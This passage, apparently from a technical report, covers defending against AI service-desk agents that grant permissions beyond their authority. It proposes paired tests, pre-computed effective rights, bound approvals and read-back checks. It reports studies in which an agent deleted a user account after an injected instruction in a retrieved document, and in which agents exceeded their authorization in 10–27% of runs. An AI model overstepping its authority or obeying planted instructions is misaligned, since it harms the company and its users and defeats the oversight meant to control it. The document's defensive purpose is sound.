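A directory may not indicate that its search results are incomplete. If the service desk agent can read Reporting Support but not the groups it belongs to, a search for the contractor's administrator rights finds none, and the agent reports that the change is safe. Restricting what an agent can read, as least privilege recommends, can therefore make its judgements about permissions less reliable. A separate service with full read access can calculate the contractor's rights and return only the result. It should return "unknown" when it cannot read a relevant group.

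### Where each view is most exposed

People who favour review, envelopes or a broker rely on different surfaces, so the same mismatch does not harm them equally.

| Mismatch | Most exposed view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation instead of the call | Review of every change | The reviewer may decide from the agent's own description |
| Route or tool name instead of parameters | Action envelope | A loosely written entry permits every use of the tool without anyone looking |
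| One change instead of the combination | Broker | It compares each request with that request's own authorization |
| Earlier version instead of the final one | Review of every change | People tend to approve a purpose and leave the details to the agent |
| Verdict after the change | Action envelope | Nobody looked beforehand, so the late verdict is the first |
| Faulty translation | Broker | It enforces the translated request exactly, including the mistake |
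| Partial records | Review of every change | A summary rarely shows what its author could not read |
| Group name instead of effective permission | Action envelope | The entry keeps permitting additions after somebody nests the group |

These are tendencies. A broker with a human approver, for example, takes on the reviewer's weaknesses as well as its own.

### Tests before deployment

Companies usually test an agent before giving it any powers, and what the test evaluates matters too. High scores for correct answers and content safety show that the agent knows how groups work and avoids harmful text, but not whether it stays within its authority. Jing and colleagues' content-safety model allowed 72 of 80 forbidden actions.

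*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) attributes the difference to where the harm lies. Harmful text is harmful in itself, so a model can learn to recognise it. The sentence "remove user 7731" is harmless or disastrous depending on whether the requester is authorised, which the sentence doesn't show. The paper describes a model trained to resist planted instructions. When a retrieved document contained a request to demonstrate account deletion on a real user, this model deleted the account, while the original model, without that training, refused. The trained model carried out 78% of such attacks. The training had apparently taught it to look for suspicious wording, which this request lacked.

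The paper concludes that training cannot make actions safe, because a model's input lacks the information about authority that it would need to judge them. That conclusion is too strong when a company supplies this information. Two of the reviewers that Jing and colleagues tested made no mistakes on the written cases when they had the full policy and all the evidence. The argument is much stronger against relying on general safety training in a model that receives only the request.

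Tests of authority are less common and harder to interpret. *DelegationBench* (2026) examines how the meaning of an authorization score changes with the answer format and with whether the model builds its own tool calls. A model that correctly answers "no" to a multiple-choice question about the contractor may still make the call when it has the tool. *DelegationBench* also cites a study of four models in which agents exceeded their authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure to finish the job than under attack, so a test made up only of attacks would miss the more common cause.

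That study appears to be *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which has the same combination of models, reasoning settings and agent software. Its runs lasted at most five minutes and 35 turns, too short to capture failures that build up over days or through long chains of delegation, so an agent that manages access for months needs longer tests.

In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) proposes a framework for deciding whether a company's agent is ready to deploy. It separates the ability to perform a task from proof that controls hold before an action takes effect. For instance, an agent may draft a change to someone's access, but the system must not write it to the identity store until role and policy checks pass. Sure also recommends replaying the same request after the authority, policy or evidence has changed. The paper gives no experimental results for the framework, but replay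 suits access changes well.

For the nested group, a tester could build pairs of directories that are identical except that Reporting Support sits inside Database Operations in only one of them. The tester would make the same request in both, then check the contractor's rights in each directory and ignore what the agent wrote. An agent that always complies or always refuses would get half the cases wrong, as in the paired cases of Jing and colleagues. The tester should run the test with the company's real enforcement points in place, and again without them, to see how much depends on the model's own judgement.

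A good test result also goes out of date. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a changed tool description can alter an agent's behaviour even when its code stays the same. The company should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

### Computing the result first

The most direct remedy is to calculate the permissions a change would produce and apply the rule to them before making the change. For the contractor, the calculation has five steps.

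1. Copy the current groups, nesting, roles and exceptions.
2. Add the contractor to Reporting Support in the copy.
3. Follow each group outwards until no new group appears. This finds Database Operations and Database Admins.
4. List the rights he would then have and subtract those he has now.
5. Refuse the change if the remainder contains anything the policy forbids him.

If R(*u*, G) is the set of rights that user *u* has in directory G, and G′ is the copy with the change, the rule applies to

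R(*u*, G′) \ R(*u*, G)

Here the difference includes administering the production databases, so the system refuses. The agent could then propose a narrower role that covers only report tickets.

The calculation has to include everyone the change affects. If an agent nests a group of 40 people inside another group, it changes 40 people's rights with one command that names none of them. The engineer made this kind of change two years earlier, and a check on it would have prevented the later problem.

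The result is only as complete as the records. For example, a rented payroll application may have its own setting that makes members of Reporting Support administrators, and the directory does not contain that setting. The copy may also be out of date. The calculation covers only one change, so Harrison and colleagues' test is needed to find out what the contractor could do next with his new rights.

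### Fixing the details of an approval

The second remedy is to bind each approval to exact parameters, as Wu and colleagues do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give an example of such a policy. For each tool, it specifies the action, the resource and a short list of permitted purposes, and ties security-sensitive details to a fixed parameter or a trusted source. They wrote the policy before the evaluation and used it for both ordinary tasks and attacks, so it could not simply be tailored to the attacks. For a service desk agent, the bound parameters would include the account, the group and the end date.

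Binding fails when the parameters stay the same but their effect changes. Suppose the manager approves the contractor's membership on Monday, while Reporting Support is still an ordinary group. On Tuesday an engineer nests it inside Database Operations, and on Wednesday the agent adds the contractor. The account, the group and the date all match the approval. A check for changes to Reporting Support could miss the nesting if the directory records it on Database Operations.

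The approval should therefore also include the calculated list of new rights, and the system should repeat the calculation just before the change. Wu and colleagues' design allows this because an approval can include facts about the surrounding system. Reviewers will have more work because changes to the directory will require repeat approvals. A company can limit the extra work by asking again only when the list of new rights has changed.

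### Reading back the result

After the change, the system can read the contractor's rights from the directory and compare them with the calculated rights. This catches errors in the calculation, a service that made a different change from the one requested, and a change somebody else made at the same time. The system has to query the directory directly, because a "success" reply from the tool shows only that the tool accepted the request.

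Reading back happens after the change, so the contractor could use his new rights for a few seconds or minutes before the system detects them. It suits changes that the company can reverse before they do much harm. For administrator rights, it should only supplement a check made before the change. The system should alert a person to any unexpected right and remove it automatically where that is safe.

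Ordinary software should make the comparison, because a second copy of the agent's model may make the same mistakes. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment, two copies of one model worked on retail and financial tasks in sequence. At least one copy failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%. Some of the second copy's failures may have come from the first copy's bad output, but the copies also tended to fail on the same tasks when they worked separately.

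The read-back can also stop working unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while showing its status as ready. The status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces none. A read-back program should report how many changes it has compared and when it last found a mismatch. The company can also plant a wrong membership in a test group every week and treat a week without an alert as a fault.
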